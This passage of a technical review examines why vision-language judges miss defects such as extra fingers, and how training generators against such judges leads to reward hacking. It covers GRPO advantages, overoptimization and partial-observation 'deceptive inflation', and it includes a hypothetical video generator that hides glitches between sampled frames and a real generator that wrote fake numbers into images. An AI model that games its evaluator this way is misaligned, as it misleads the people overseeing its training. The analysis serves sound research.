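Judging the ice block requires a comparison of this kind, between the expected amount of ice and the visible amount. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both got 35% of the size-ratio questions right, less than GPT-5.2. Those questions compare two objects, not one object at two times, but the skill is similar. A model that can't tell whether one object is a third or half the size of another will probably struggle to notice that melting ice has grown, even if it can explain why that shouldn't happen.

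## Fine detail and structure in still images

An automated judge needs only a single image to count the fingers on a hand, without reasoning about physics or remembering earlier frames, but it can still miss a structural artifact such as an extra finger. The finger may disappear when software shrinks the image, or the encoder may not represent it. The judge may also encode the finger correctly but answer based on how hands usually look.

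### A finger at 224 pixels

Inbasekar and colleagues argue that VBench misses subtle defects partly because several of its metrics shrink every frame to 224 by 224 pixels. We can work out what this does to a finger. If an image P pixels tall shows a scene H metres tall, a finger 17 millimetres wide covers

$$w = \frac{0.017 \times P}{H} \text{ pixels}$$

| Shot | Height of scene | 1080p original | 582 pixels tall (WBench judge) | 224 pixels tall (VBench) |
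|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length person | 1.8 m | 10.2 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Person from the waist up | 0.9 m | 20.4 | 11.0 | 4.2 |
| Close-up of a hand | 0.25 m | 73 | 40 | 15 |

In the shrunken full-length shot, each pixel covers 8 millimetres of the scene, so the gaps between relaxed fingers mostly vanish. A normal hand becomes a blur about 11 pixels wide. A sixth finger adds two pixels, but so would a slightly larger hand. A hand near the side of the picture may not reach the encoder, because VBench prepares images for CLIP by scaling the shorter side to 224 pixels and keeping only the central square, which discards 44% of a widescreen frame.

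The encoder then divides what is left into patches. AISBench's *VBench Local Cache Dependency List* lists two versions of CLIP, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, for metrics including background consistency and aesthetic quality. The number at the end of each name is the patch width in pixels, so the image becomes 49 patches in the first version and 256 in the second. An adult hand in the full-length shot, about 23 pixels long, could fit inside a single 32-pixel patch, and one finger would fill about 2% of that patch. With 14-pixel patches, the hand would spread over only a few. The encoder might still detect that something about the hand is odd, but it has very little detail for counting the fingers.

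### WorldJen's case against VBench

It is less clear how much this loss affects rankings. Inbasekar and colleagues ran VBench on the same 300 videos they had used for WorldJen. In May 2026, WorldJen's judge, Gemini 3 Flash, put all 15 pairs of generators in the same order as human voters, and VBench did so for 11. VBench ranked Hunyuan v1.5 second of the six generators and Kling v2.6 Pro fourth, while voters ranked Hunyuan fifth and Kling second.

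Inbasekar and colleagues mainly attribute this to VBench's scores being too close together. On subject consistency, background consistency and smoothness of motion, the best and worst generators were at most 0.031 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so small fluctuations could determine their order. They call resolution a contributing factor, but they don't report running the same metrics on larger frames, which would show how much it contributes.

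The comparison also favours WorldJen. Voters were told to judge faithfulness to the prompt, "not visual polish". WorldJen's questions to its judge include faithfulness, but none of the VBench metrics in this comparison measures it. A metric could therefore be excellent at detecting malformed hands and still not match these voters' judgments.

Judges can disagree about how well generators depict people even when they see full-size frames. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both received frames at the original resolution for the "human fidelity" questions, but their rankings of the six generators on that dimension had a correlation of only 0.49. That figure is imprecise because it is based on only six generators.

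### What the encoder keeps

The caption "a woman waving" fits a picture equally well whether the hand has five fingers or six, so training CLIP to match pictures with captions does little to make it represent the difference. Fréchet video distance has a similar problem with motion.

Vision encoders seem to preserve the number of legs an animal has, contrary to the argument's prediction that they will discard the number of parts. *Vision Language Models are Biased* trained a simple classifier on the output of VLMs' vision encoders, and it counted animals' legs with 95.26% accuracy. The five VLMs in the main test of May 2025, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, scored 2.12%. The two figures probably describe different systems, because the encoders presumably came from open models, as the commercial ones don't provide access to theirs. The classifier may also have relied partly on traces of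 editing, because an image editor had added every extra leg.

The researchers tested each image with its longer side at 384, 768 and 1,152 pixels. Accuracy was so low that it could hardly fall, yet higher resolution barely raised it. However, the models did worse on altered car logos (0.44%) than on altered shoe logos (17.57%), and the paper suggests that this is because logos look smaller on cars. Lost detail is therefore a poor explanation for a missed leg, which is a large part of an animal, but a much better one for a missed finger in a wide shot.

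### When expectation wins

The autumn 2026 version of *CounterCount* has the most recent results on altered familiar objects. It contains 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and the same rabbit with four ears. Sixteen VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, had to choose the right count from four options with extended reasoning switched off. They averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. The best open models did better on the altered pictures, with 64.6% for Gemma-4-31B and 62.1% for Qwen3.8-27B.

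People scored 98.9% and 97.5% by majority vote of 25 people per picture, so one person would probably do a little worse. The models' 49.5% can't be compared directly with the 2.12% from 2025 because the tests differ. *CounterCount* covers many kinds of objects and offers four choices, so guessing alone would give 25%.

When the models were wrong, they gave the object's usual count 77% of the time. They also overlooked missing parts more often than added ones, giving the usual count in 64 to 67% of cases when an edit removed a part and 22 to 36% when it added one. A judge may therefore be more likely to pass a hand with four fingers than one with six.

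*CDH-Bench* (2026), which also uses matched pairs, argues that when a model succeeds on the normal picture and fails on the altered one, expectation is probably overriding the image. That doesn't quite follow, because a model that can't count and always gives the usual number would produce the same pattern.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, found a better way to tell the two apart, which is to put solved examples in the prompt before asking about a new picture. The examples mix normal and altered objects to make it clear that the task is to report what is visible, but they contain no information about the new picture. If accuracy rises, the model must have been able to read the picture already.

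In October 2026, sixteen examples raised Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on normal ones. The tasks covered counts, colours, shapes of road signs, directions and positions. On counting alone, accuracy rose by 29.4 points for altered animals but fell by 6.3 points for normal ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to weak counting. A model that counts a dog's legs instead of answering "four" from expectation will sometimes miscount a normal dog. Expectation had therefore hidden a real but not very reliable ability to count. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained much less overall.

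*Vision Language Models are Biased* had reported that such examples didn't help, and that some models' responses questioned whether the examples were valid. The later study used different models and balanced the answers among its examples, and either change could explain the new result.

Gentler reminders help less. In *CounterCount*, a warning that some images were altered raised average accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. Strengthening 14 open models' attention to the altered part raised it by 3.3 points. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models crops and enlargements of the altered region. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but did little for several open models, and made some of them worse. The researchers made the test deliberately harsh by stressing the usual answer in the prompt before asking the question. Under those conditions, in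 July 2026, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on normal images and 46.7% on altered ones.

All of these questions tell the model where to look, but a judge scoring an image has to find the problem itself.

### Scoring spoiled images

Khan and colleagues tested that harder task with FOCUS, a benchmark from April 2026. Gemini-3-Pro-Image made a good image for each of 750 prompts. Gemini-3.1-Pro then wrote an instruction for spoiling each image, for example by making a shadow point towards the light, and Gemini-3-Pro-Image carried out the edit. Human reviewers kept the edits that added a subtle but real error, discarded those too obvious, and set aside harmless ones as a control. Another part of the benchmark was built the same way from written answers about pictures.

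FOCUS has 4,089 edited items in 40 categories. One category is the control, with 992 items. The other 39 cover different kinds of error and contain 3,097 items, 1,844 of them in generated images.

Khan and colleagues gave the images to four judges at their highest reasoning settings. In single-answer scoring, the judge rated the original and the spoiled image separately, and an error counted as missed if the score stayed the same. In pairwise comparison, the judge saw both images, once in each order, and had to pick the original. Some prompts also named the qualities to judge, or "axes", such as faithfulness to the prompt or image quality. In a third method, the judge scored the spoiled image with the original as a reference, and a perfect score counted as a miss.

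| Share of image errors missed, April 2026 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer, plain prompt | 46.2% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| Single-answer, named axes | 33.0% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 46.5% |
| Scored against the original | 21.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| Pairwise, plain prompt | 31.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% | 32.8% |
| Pairwise, named axes | 17.7% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 25.9% |

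With a plain prompt, about half of the errors did not change the score. The same judges missed 32 to 44% of the errors in written answers, so they did worse on images. These figures describe the judges of early 2026, and newer models have since replaced all four.

Pairwise comparison with named axes missed at most about half as many errors as plain single-answer scoring. A second image can't restore detail that the encoder has lost from the first, so many of the errors that plain scoring missed must have been visible to the judge. The judge may not have checked for them, or may have treated them as too minor to lower the score. Gemini-3.1-Pro named a few errors in its explanations but didn't penalise them, which is direct evidence that some missed errors were visible to it. There were more of these errors in single-answer scoring than in pairwise comparison.

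### The cost of comparing

The harmless edits make these results look less impressive. Scores should stay the same after such an edit, but they often changed:

| How often the single score changed, April 2026 | Plain prompt, error | Plain prompt, harmless edit | Named axes, error | Named axes, harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 53.8% | 45.3% | 67.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.4% | 37.3% | 66.0% | 57.0% |
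| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.9% | 36.0% | 57.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.2% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 39.8% |

The Verdict Grounding Score subtracts how often judges change their scores after harmless edits from how often they do so after errors. The difference is only 8.5 to 13.5 percentage points with a plain prompt and 9.0 to 13.7 when the prompt names the axes. Naming the axes made the judges change their scores more often, but the increase was almost as large for harmless edits as for errors. This comparison slightly understates the judges' ability because it ignores whether scores rose or fell, and an error probably lowers the score more consistently than a harmless edit does.

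Pairwise comparison has a worse problem with harmless edits. When one image is a harmlessly edited copy of the other, neither is better, so the judge should call a tie. With named axes, the four judges called a tie on only 11 to 19% of these pairs. With a plain prompt, they did so on 20 to 35%. These false preferences also cast some doubt on the low miss rates. If editing leaves slight traces, a judge that prefers the untouched image will appear to catch errors. Comparing a spoiled image with a harmlessly edited one would remove that clue, because both images would have been edited.

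Khan and colleagues still recommend comparing images in pairs on named axes, which makes sense when one image is known to be worse. When two images are of similar quality, the judge's choice is weak evidence that one is better.

### Which errors, and whose

Errors in physical plausibility, such as a glass that falls without breaking or ice that doesn't melt, were the hardest for judges to catch in both single-answer scoring and pairwise comparison. Errors in scene coherence, such as a photographic person in a flat cartoon, were the easiest. Errors in written text became surprisingly hard to catch when judges had the original as a reference.

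That may be because the spoiled image looks almost identical to the reference. When Khan and colleagues used an equally correct reference that looked different, the share of errors missed fell from 21.7% to 16.5% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and from 27.8% to 17.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. A judge that relies on overall resemblance would likely behave this way, since one wrong letter on a sign hardly changes how alike two images look.

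More reasoning didn't reliably help. When judges scored single images on named axes, the medium reasoning setting worked best and the high setting produced many misses. In pairwise comparison, more reasoning generally made the results worse. Khan and colleagues had no access to the models' reasoning and could only speculate about the cause.

In FOCUS, Gemini models made both the images and the errors, and Gemini-3.1-Pro was the best judge of them. Its lead may be real, but it might also find it easier to recognise the kinds of errors it would produce itself. Testing the judges on errors from several editors would show whether the lead holds. Errors made on request may also differ from those generators make by accident. None of the 21 kinds of image error is specifically a malformed body, so FOCUS gives only indirect evidence about extra fingers, unlike the artifact pairs researchers use to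 test reward models.

### Scientific figures

In a scientific figure, a small error such as a reversed arrow can change the meaning while the picture still looks fine. *Blind Frames, Broken Stories*, a 2026 paper on turning research papers into short videos, tested whether VLMs could check such figures before anyone animated them. It used 70 figures with deliberate errors to test DeepSeek-VL2, Qwen3.6-VL, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models missed up to 86% of the errors and rejected up to 86% of the correct figures.

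These are the worst results for each kind of mistake, and they may come from different models. Either one alone makes a checker nearly useless. A model that passes 86% of the faulty figures can't have a Youden's J above 0.14, even if it passes every correct one. The same limit applies to a model that rejects 86% of the correct figures.

The paper names three recurring failures: "knowledge contamination", "spatial insensitivity" and a "chain-of-thought paradox". The first sounds like the tendency to report an animal's usual number of legs. This is a particular risk with figures from new papers, where an unusual result may be correct. A model that relies on prior knowledge could reject that result and pass a mistake that looks familiar. Asking the models to reason step by step was not enough to make them reliable.

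## How an unseen defect becomes a reward error

A judge that can't detect a sixth finger gives some pictures the wrong score, but it doesn't follow that training on those scores will produce more six-fingered hands. They might become more common, stay as common as they were, or even become rarer. The argument for expecting harm has three premises:

1. People value some attribute of the output, and the reward leaves it out.
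2. The generator can vary that attribute.
3. Training or selection pushes the generator toward higher reward.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect training to worsen attributes the judge can't see. A reward combines many qualities into one number, so very different outputs can get the same score, and training moves into these blind spots because high scores are easier to earn there. But these premises show only that nothing pushes an unseen attribute up, and whether anything pushes it down depends on how it relates to what the judge does score.

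One possibility is that the attribute doesn't affect the score and improving it doesn't reduce anything the judge rewards. Two pictures that differ only in a sixth finger then get the same score, so training neither encourages nor discourages the extra finger. The share of malformed hands can still drift, because training compares images in small groups and a six-fingered picture will sometimes win on its lighting, but the drift isn't biased in either direction.

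In a trade-off, the score still ignores the attribute, but improving the attribute reduces something the score rewards. For example, fast motion tends to blur frames. A judge that rates frames one at a time rewards sharpness, so the generator can raise its score by reducing motion.

In an inversion, the judge treats the defect as a merit, as when CLIP similarity between successive frames rewards stillness.

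A little algebra covers all three. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each sample by 1 + ηA, where A measures how far its score lies above the average and η is a small number. The average of any attribute u then changes by

$$\Delta \bar{u} = \eta \,\operatorname{Cov}(u, A)$$

The covariance is zero under indifference and negative in a trade-off or an inversion. Training uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish a trade-off from an inversion, but a researcher can by editing only the defect. If adding the defect raises the score, the judge is rewarding the defect itself, which is an inversion. If the score stays the same, any pressure toward the defect comes from a trade-off, in which avoiding the defect lowers the score in other ways.

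### When no harm follows

The covariance can also be positive. Improving the rewarded quality then improves the omitted one too, so the first premise does not hold in practice. The image-feature metric in the robot tests has no term for physics, but it drops when a hand melts, so training on it would probably discourage melting hands.

The second premise fails when the samples don't differ. If every clip in a group flickers equally, none can gain or lose by it. The premise nearly fails when the defect is very rare. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that wrong scores hardly affect the result when they apply to outputs the starting model almost never produces. But the starting probability allowed by the bound shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a defect rare enough to ignore in a short run can matter in a long one.

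The third premise fails when developers use the judge only to rank finished generators, or stop training early.

A wrong score can be harmless even when all three premises hold. Shang and colleagues show that an output generally doesn't gain probability if its wrong score is still below the average score at the start of training. If that average is 3 and the judge gives a 2 to a malformed hand that deserves a 1, training will still make such hands rarer. Some errors even help. When a model produces a mediocre output more often than the best one, accurate scores can keep training near the mediocre output for a very long time, and scoring that output too low gets training moving again. The proofs cover a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients, and the supporting experiments used language models.

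### A trade-off in numbers

Suppose a generator has one unit of effort to divide between quality the judge scores, s, and quality it may miss, u. People value √s + √u, so each kind of quality has diminishing returns. The judge gives the unseen kind a weight w between 0 and 1:

$$\text{people: } \sqrt{s} + \sqrt{u} \qquad \text{judge: } \sqrt{s} + w\sqrt{u} \qquad s + u = 1$$

At the judge's optimum, moving a little effort from one kind to the other can't raise the score, so 1/√s = w/√u. This gives u = w²s, and because the two add up to 1,

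$$u = \frac{w^2}{1+w^2}, \qquad \text{value to people} = \frac{1+w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}$$

| Judge's weight on unseen quality (w) | Effort spent on it | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | 8% | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.34 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.41 |

A judge that is completely blind to u lowers the value people get by 0.41. A judge that gives u 30% of its proper weight recovers more than half of that loss, although the generator puts only 8% of its effort into u, because the first small improvement in a neglected quality adds a lot of value. If people valued s + u instead, a blind judge wouldn't lower the value they get.

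Training on the blind judge can also improve a generator before making it worse. A generator that starts with s = 0.1 and u = 0.9 has a value of 1.26 to people. As training shifts effort toward s, that value rises to 1.41 at an even split and then falls to 1.00, while the judge's score rises steadily from 0.32 to 1.00. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says reward hacking has occurred when training on a correlated reward leaves the model worse, by the true measure, than it was at the start. This generator meets that criterion because its value drops from 1.26 to 1.00. A generator that started with s and u both at 0.2, wasting most of its effort, would not meet it, because its value would rise from 0.89 to 1.00, even though it could have reached 1.41.

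Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, people's utility rises with every attribute, but limited resources stop all the attributes from rising together. Each attribute has a minimum, and the reward counts only some of the attributes. If optimisation runs to completion and settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute and score higher.

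The harm depends on how bad the minimum is. A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. There is a limit to how bad a picture can be, so the first theorem is more relevant here.

The assumption to check is that the attributes compete for a shared resource. This is plausible for motion and sharpness, but a normal hand doesn't obviously take more effort to draw than a six-fingered one, so the theorem gives a stronger reason to expect lost motion than extra fingers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that optimising a partial reward helps at first, provided that the reward covers the attributes where an extra unit of resources benefits people most and that the optimiser doesn't waste resources. The generator that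 starts at s = 0.1 meets these conditions until it reaches the even split.

### What GRPO does with the scores

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a language model in mathematics, and developers now use the same formula for images and video. GRPO reinforces each of the G samples in a group according to its advantage, calculated from the judge's scores r₁ to r_G:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

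Training makes a sample with a negative advantage less likely. For example, a group might contain four clips for a prompt that asks for a dancer. She dances in two of them, and in the other two she barely moves but the frames are very clean.

| Clip | Judge's score | Advantage | People's score | Advantage if people scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 0.70 | −1.18 | 0.85 | +0.94 |
| Moving | 0.72 | −0.78 | 0.87 | +1.06 |
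| Nearly still | 0.80 | +0.78 | 0.50 | −1.06 |
| Nearly still | 0.82 | +1.18 | 0.52 | −0.94 |

Every sign is reversed, even though the judge and people agree on which moving clip is better and which still clip is better. By the covariance formula, a step with η = 0.1 raises the judge's average from 0.760 to 0.765 but lowers people's from 0.685 to 0.668, so a developer who watched only the reward would see an improvement.

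Dividing by the standard deviation makes a small bias more dangerous. The judge's scores span 0.12 and people's span 0.37, but both produce advantages of about 1. If the judge's scores were ten times closer together, from 0.754 to 0.766, the advantages would be the same. A preference for stillness too slight to notice in the scores can therefore determine the direction of a full-sized update.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this the "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking in image generators. The judges they studied give nearly identical scores to similar images, and the update grows as the spread of the scores shrinks. The amplified differences that are random should largely cancel over many groups, but a consistent bias adds up. They propose having the judge compare the images in pairs and using each image's win rate as its reward.

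Win rates would not correct the error for the four clips if the judge also ranks stiller clips higher when it compares them. The win rates would be 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and the advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, with the signs still reversed. Any four clips that the judge puts in a consistent order get these same advantages, however similar the clips are. Win rates can therefore help only to the extent that the judge compares clips more reliably than it scores them.

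*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) proves that, for large groups, the normalised advantage is a biased estimate of the true one and can greatly overstate it. The paper suggests, among other things, filtering out prompts whose samples all score alike and dropping the division. Without the division, the four advantages run from −0.06 to 0.06, so the step is much smaller but still goes in the wrong direction.

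### How long a flawed reward keeps helping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when language models are optimised against a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its "gold" scores determined which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices and then optimised language models against them. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

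They describe the gold score R with two formulas, one for picking the best of n samples and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised outputs have moved from the starting model's. The term with α is the early gain and the term with β is the later loss, so best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results with up to 1,000 samples, and it still held with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which means a slower decline.

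Random error can't explain the decline. If the reward equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then on average a gain of 1 in the reward brings a gold gain of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

A noisy judge wastes some of the optimisation, but more optimisation still helps. The gold score falls only if its link to the judge's score breaks down. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the outputs leave the range on which the reward model was trained, and they note the resemblance to a reward that omits relevant features. Unreliable raters and a perceptual gap are therefore different problems for training, even if they lower a judge's measured agreement with people by the same amount.

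The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. It is 0.43 for the best of three clips and 5.9 for the best of 1,000, so light filtering leaves little room to exploit the judge. Reinforcement learning diverges much more for the same gain, so its figures aren't comparable with these.

GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, penalizes divergence from a reference model. Gao and colleagues, using an older training method, found that such a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that other settings might change this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much divergence to allow for a reward model built from a given number of comparisons.

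The set-up has a limitation for studying perceptual gaps, because a defect that the gold model missed would never appear in the results. The small models have the same architecture as the gold model and learned from its choices. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out errors by the evaluators themselves, and they give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

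### When the judge receives part of the clip

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who observe only part of what happened, which is close to the position of a judge that receives sampled frames. Let G(x) be the true value of a clip x, and O(x) the part that reaches the evaluator. The evaluator fills in the rest using a belief B about which clips could lie behind those frames, so training maximises

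$$G_{\text{obs}}(x) = \sum_{x'} B(x' \mid O(x))\, G(x')$$

The formula gives the clip's expected quality under the evaluator's assumptions about the part it didn't see. An automated judge doesn't need to hold beliefs for the formula to apply. If it sees 16 clean frames out of 192 and gives the clip full marks, it has scored the clip as if the other 176 were also clean.

Their main theorem compares a model that is optimal for G_obs but not G with one that is optimal for G but not G_obs. Relative to the second model, the first must show at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the evaluator overestimates the first model's outputs by more, so they look better. In "overjustification", the evaluator underestimates the first model's outputs by less, but their true value is lower. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

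In their example of inflation, an assistant that installs software can suppress error messages. If the evaluator takes a log without errors as a sign of success, training favours suppressing them. A video generator scored on one frame every half second could inflate its score by producing clean frames at those moments and glitches in between. It could also overjustify by making a gymnast hold each stage of a backflip long enough to appear in a sampled frame, which would ruin the movement. Both video cases are hypothetical, and the theorem doesn't show how easily training would produce them.

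The theorem assumes that the same clip always yields the same observation, as when sampling times are fixed. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator whose choices follow its estimates in a regular way. An evaluator that knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly would value the model's clips correctly even without observing anything, but only on average, and GRPO cancels any correction that is the same for every clip in a group.

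Knowing about the blind spot doesn't always remove the problem. Lang and colleagues prove that even if the designer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly, some different sets of values can lead to identical choices, so no amount of data can separate them. For video, knowing which frames the judge skipped doesn't reveal how much people would mind what is in them. In four small simulations where ordinary training picked the wrong action, accounting for the evaluator's beliefs fixed three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck.

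*Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* (2025) describes a similar problem in models trained to caption videos. When a few frames are enough to predict the caption, the model learns to rely on them and neglect the rest. VLM judges learn partly from captioned video, so this may be one reason they miss defects.

### Harmless in a ranking, harmful in training

A leaderboard compares a handful of finished generators, while training can move through endless small variations of one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show why this matters. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, here two generators a and b, that the rewards put in opposite orders:

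$$J_{\text{judge}}(a) < J_{\text{judge}}(b) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{people}}(a) > J_{\text{people}}(b)$$

A reward ranks generators by J, the average reward each one earns. For any finite set of generators that don't all behave alike, some reward differs from people's ranking, perhaps by calling a tie, but never reverses it. Once the set includes every small variation around some generator, a reward that never reverses people's ranking must either match it exactly or score every generator equally.

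A judge that matches human ratings on everything except hands, which it ignores, may still rank six generators correctly, because the generator with the best hands may also have the best lighting. But some of all the possible variations will have slightly better lighting and much worse hands, and the judge will score those higher.

One of their examples shows how a partial reward can be safe when the options are limited. A robot can clean any of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's preferences. If the reward counts only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

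The definition is strict, since a single reversed pair makes a reward hackable, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. Their proofs also assume a finite environment. Still, the result means we can't infer from a correct leaderboard that the same judge is safe to train on.

Training also changes what the judge has to score. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy on benchmark pairs can be misleading when the model in training produces different outputs. They also prove that training is slow, even with a perfectly accurate reward, if the outputs the model is likely to produce all get nearly the same score, and that the same reward may separate one model's outputs well and another's poorly. A judge with a perceptual gap could therefore become less useful for training as the generator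 improves. Once the generator has fixed the errors the judge detects, more of the remaining differences are ones the judge misses or misreads, and GRPO enlarges whatever differences in score are left.

Studies of language models also found that a reward model's accuracy is a limited guide to how well training with it will work. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores strongly indicate how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the model trained with it.

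Repeated updates can make a rare defect common. Suppose 1% of a generator's clips have a defect that slightly raises the judge's score, and each update multiplies the odds of producing it by 1.05. After 100 updates, the odds are 131 times higher, and 57% of the clips have the defect. If the defect had no effect on the score, the share would stay near 1%. A test of the judge on 100 clips from the starting generator would have included about one with the defect, too few to affect the judge's measured agreement with people.

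## Image generators trained against judges that miss defects

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) describe an early case of an image generator fooling a VLM in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on prompts that asked for a specific number of animals, and it learned to add text resembling that number to its pictures. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

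LLaVA, an open VLM from 2023, wrote a short description of each image, and a language metric measured how closely its meaning matched the prompt. The reward included no explicit count, so if writing in the image led LLaVA to describe six turtles, the image scored well however many turtles it contained. This may not have been a perceptual gap, because LLaVA might have counted the turtles correctly without the writing. The writing must have raised the score, since an inability to count would not by itself give the generator a reason to add it.

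Black and colleagues picked by hand the last version of the generator before its images deteriorated, rather than using a KL penalty to keep it close to its starting point. They report on the project's web page that training on any of their objectives eventually destroyed all meaningful content. For example, rewarding images that are hard to compress ended in pure noise.

### One generator, four rewards

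Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several kinds of reward on the same generator. In January 2026 they reported training Janus-Pro, an open image generator, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of four rewards:

- HPS, which predicts which image people would prefer
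- Grounding DINO, a detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS and the detector together

Training mostly improved the scores closest to the reward. With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but scores for correct objects and for matching the prompt fell. The smaller model's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. With the detector or the fine-tuned VLM, the reward rose, but HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA (an automated measure of image quality) fell. PickScore and two VLM-based scores did not rise consistently under any reward. The mixture gave steadier but smaller gains.

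Rewards from HPS gave the images oversaturated colours, and adding the detector did not fix this. Rewards from the detector and the fine-tuned VLM produced simple scenes centred on the requested object. *GDRO* (2026) reports that training another generator on a detector reward had a similar effect, giving flat, drawing-like images with plain backgrounds. A reward for readable text made the lettering larger and bolder, but other things in the prompt disappeared from the images.

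Malformed objects appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues show bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They call this a universal failure and say the generator exploits a loophole.

The paper's results support a weaker claim, that training failed to remove these defects. Its own artifact score did not rise meaningfully under any of the four rewards. On EvalAlign, a benchmark scored by a fine-tuned VLM, the smaller model's faithfulness to reality was 0.76 before training and between 0.76 and 0.78 afterwards. Faithfulness should have dropped if the rewards had strongly favoured malformed objects. We would expect nearly level scores like these if the defects had little effect on the rewards. Having people count the malformed images before and after training would have been a better test, but there was no such count.

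### Clean and defective images

Hong and colleagues also tested the rewards directly. For each of 202 prompts or prompt repeats, they paired a clean image with one that people had marked as containing an artifact, then checked which image each judge scored higher. They counted a tie as half a correct answer.

| Judge, January 2026 | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
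| ImageReward (preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward (VLM) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO (detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned VLM (prompt match) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS (preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

The detector and the fine-tuned VLM come closest to scoring images without regard to artifacts, with ties on more than 70% of the pairs. When their scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times in four, so these judges may slightly discourage artifacts. Many of the ties are also reasonable given what each judge was built to assess, because a bent racket is still a racket and a picture of one can match its prompt.

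HPS never tied, but its accuracy was close to chance. It got 108 pairs right, while coin flips would get 101 right on average, give or take about 7. Its score varies from image to image for reasons that have little to do with the defect.

The Aesthetic Score and MANIQA preferred the defective image more often than chance would explain. This looks like inversion, where the judge treats a defect as a merit, but it could also be a trade-off, because the images in each pair differed in more than the defect. The defective one may have had richer colour or more texture. Hong and colleagues did not train a generator on either score, so the study doesn't show what one would learn from them.

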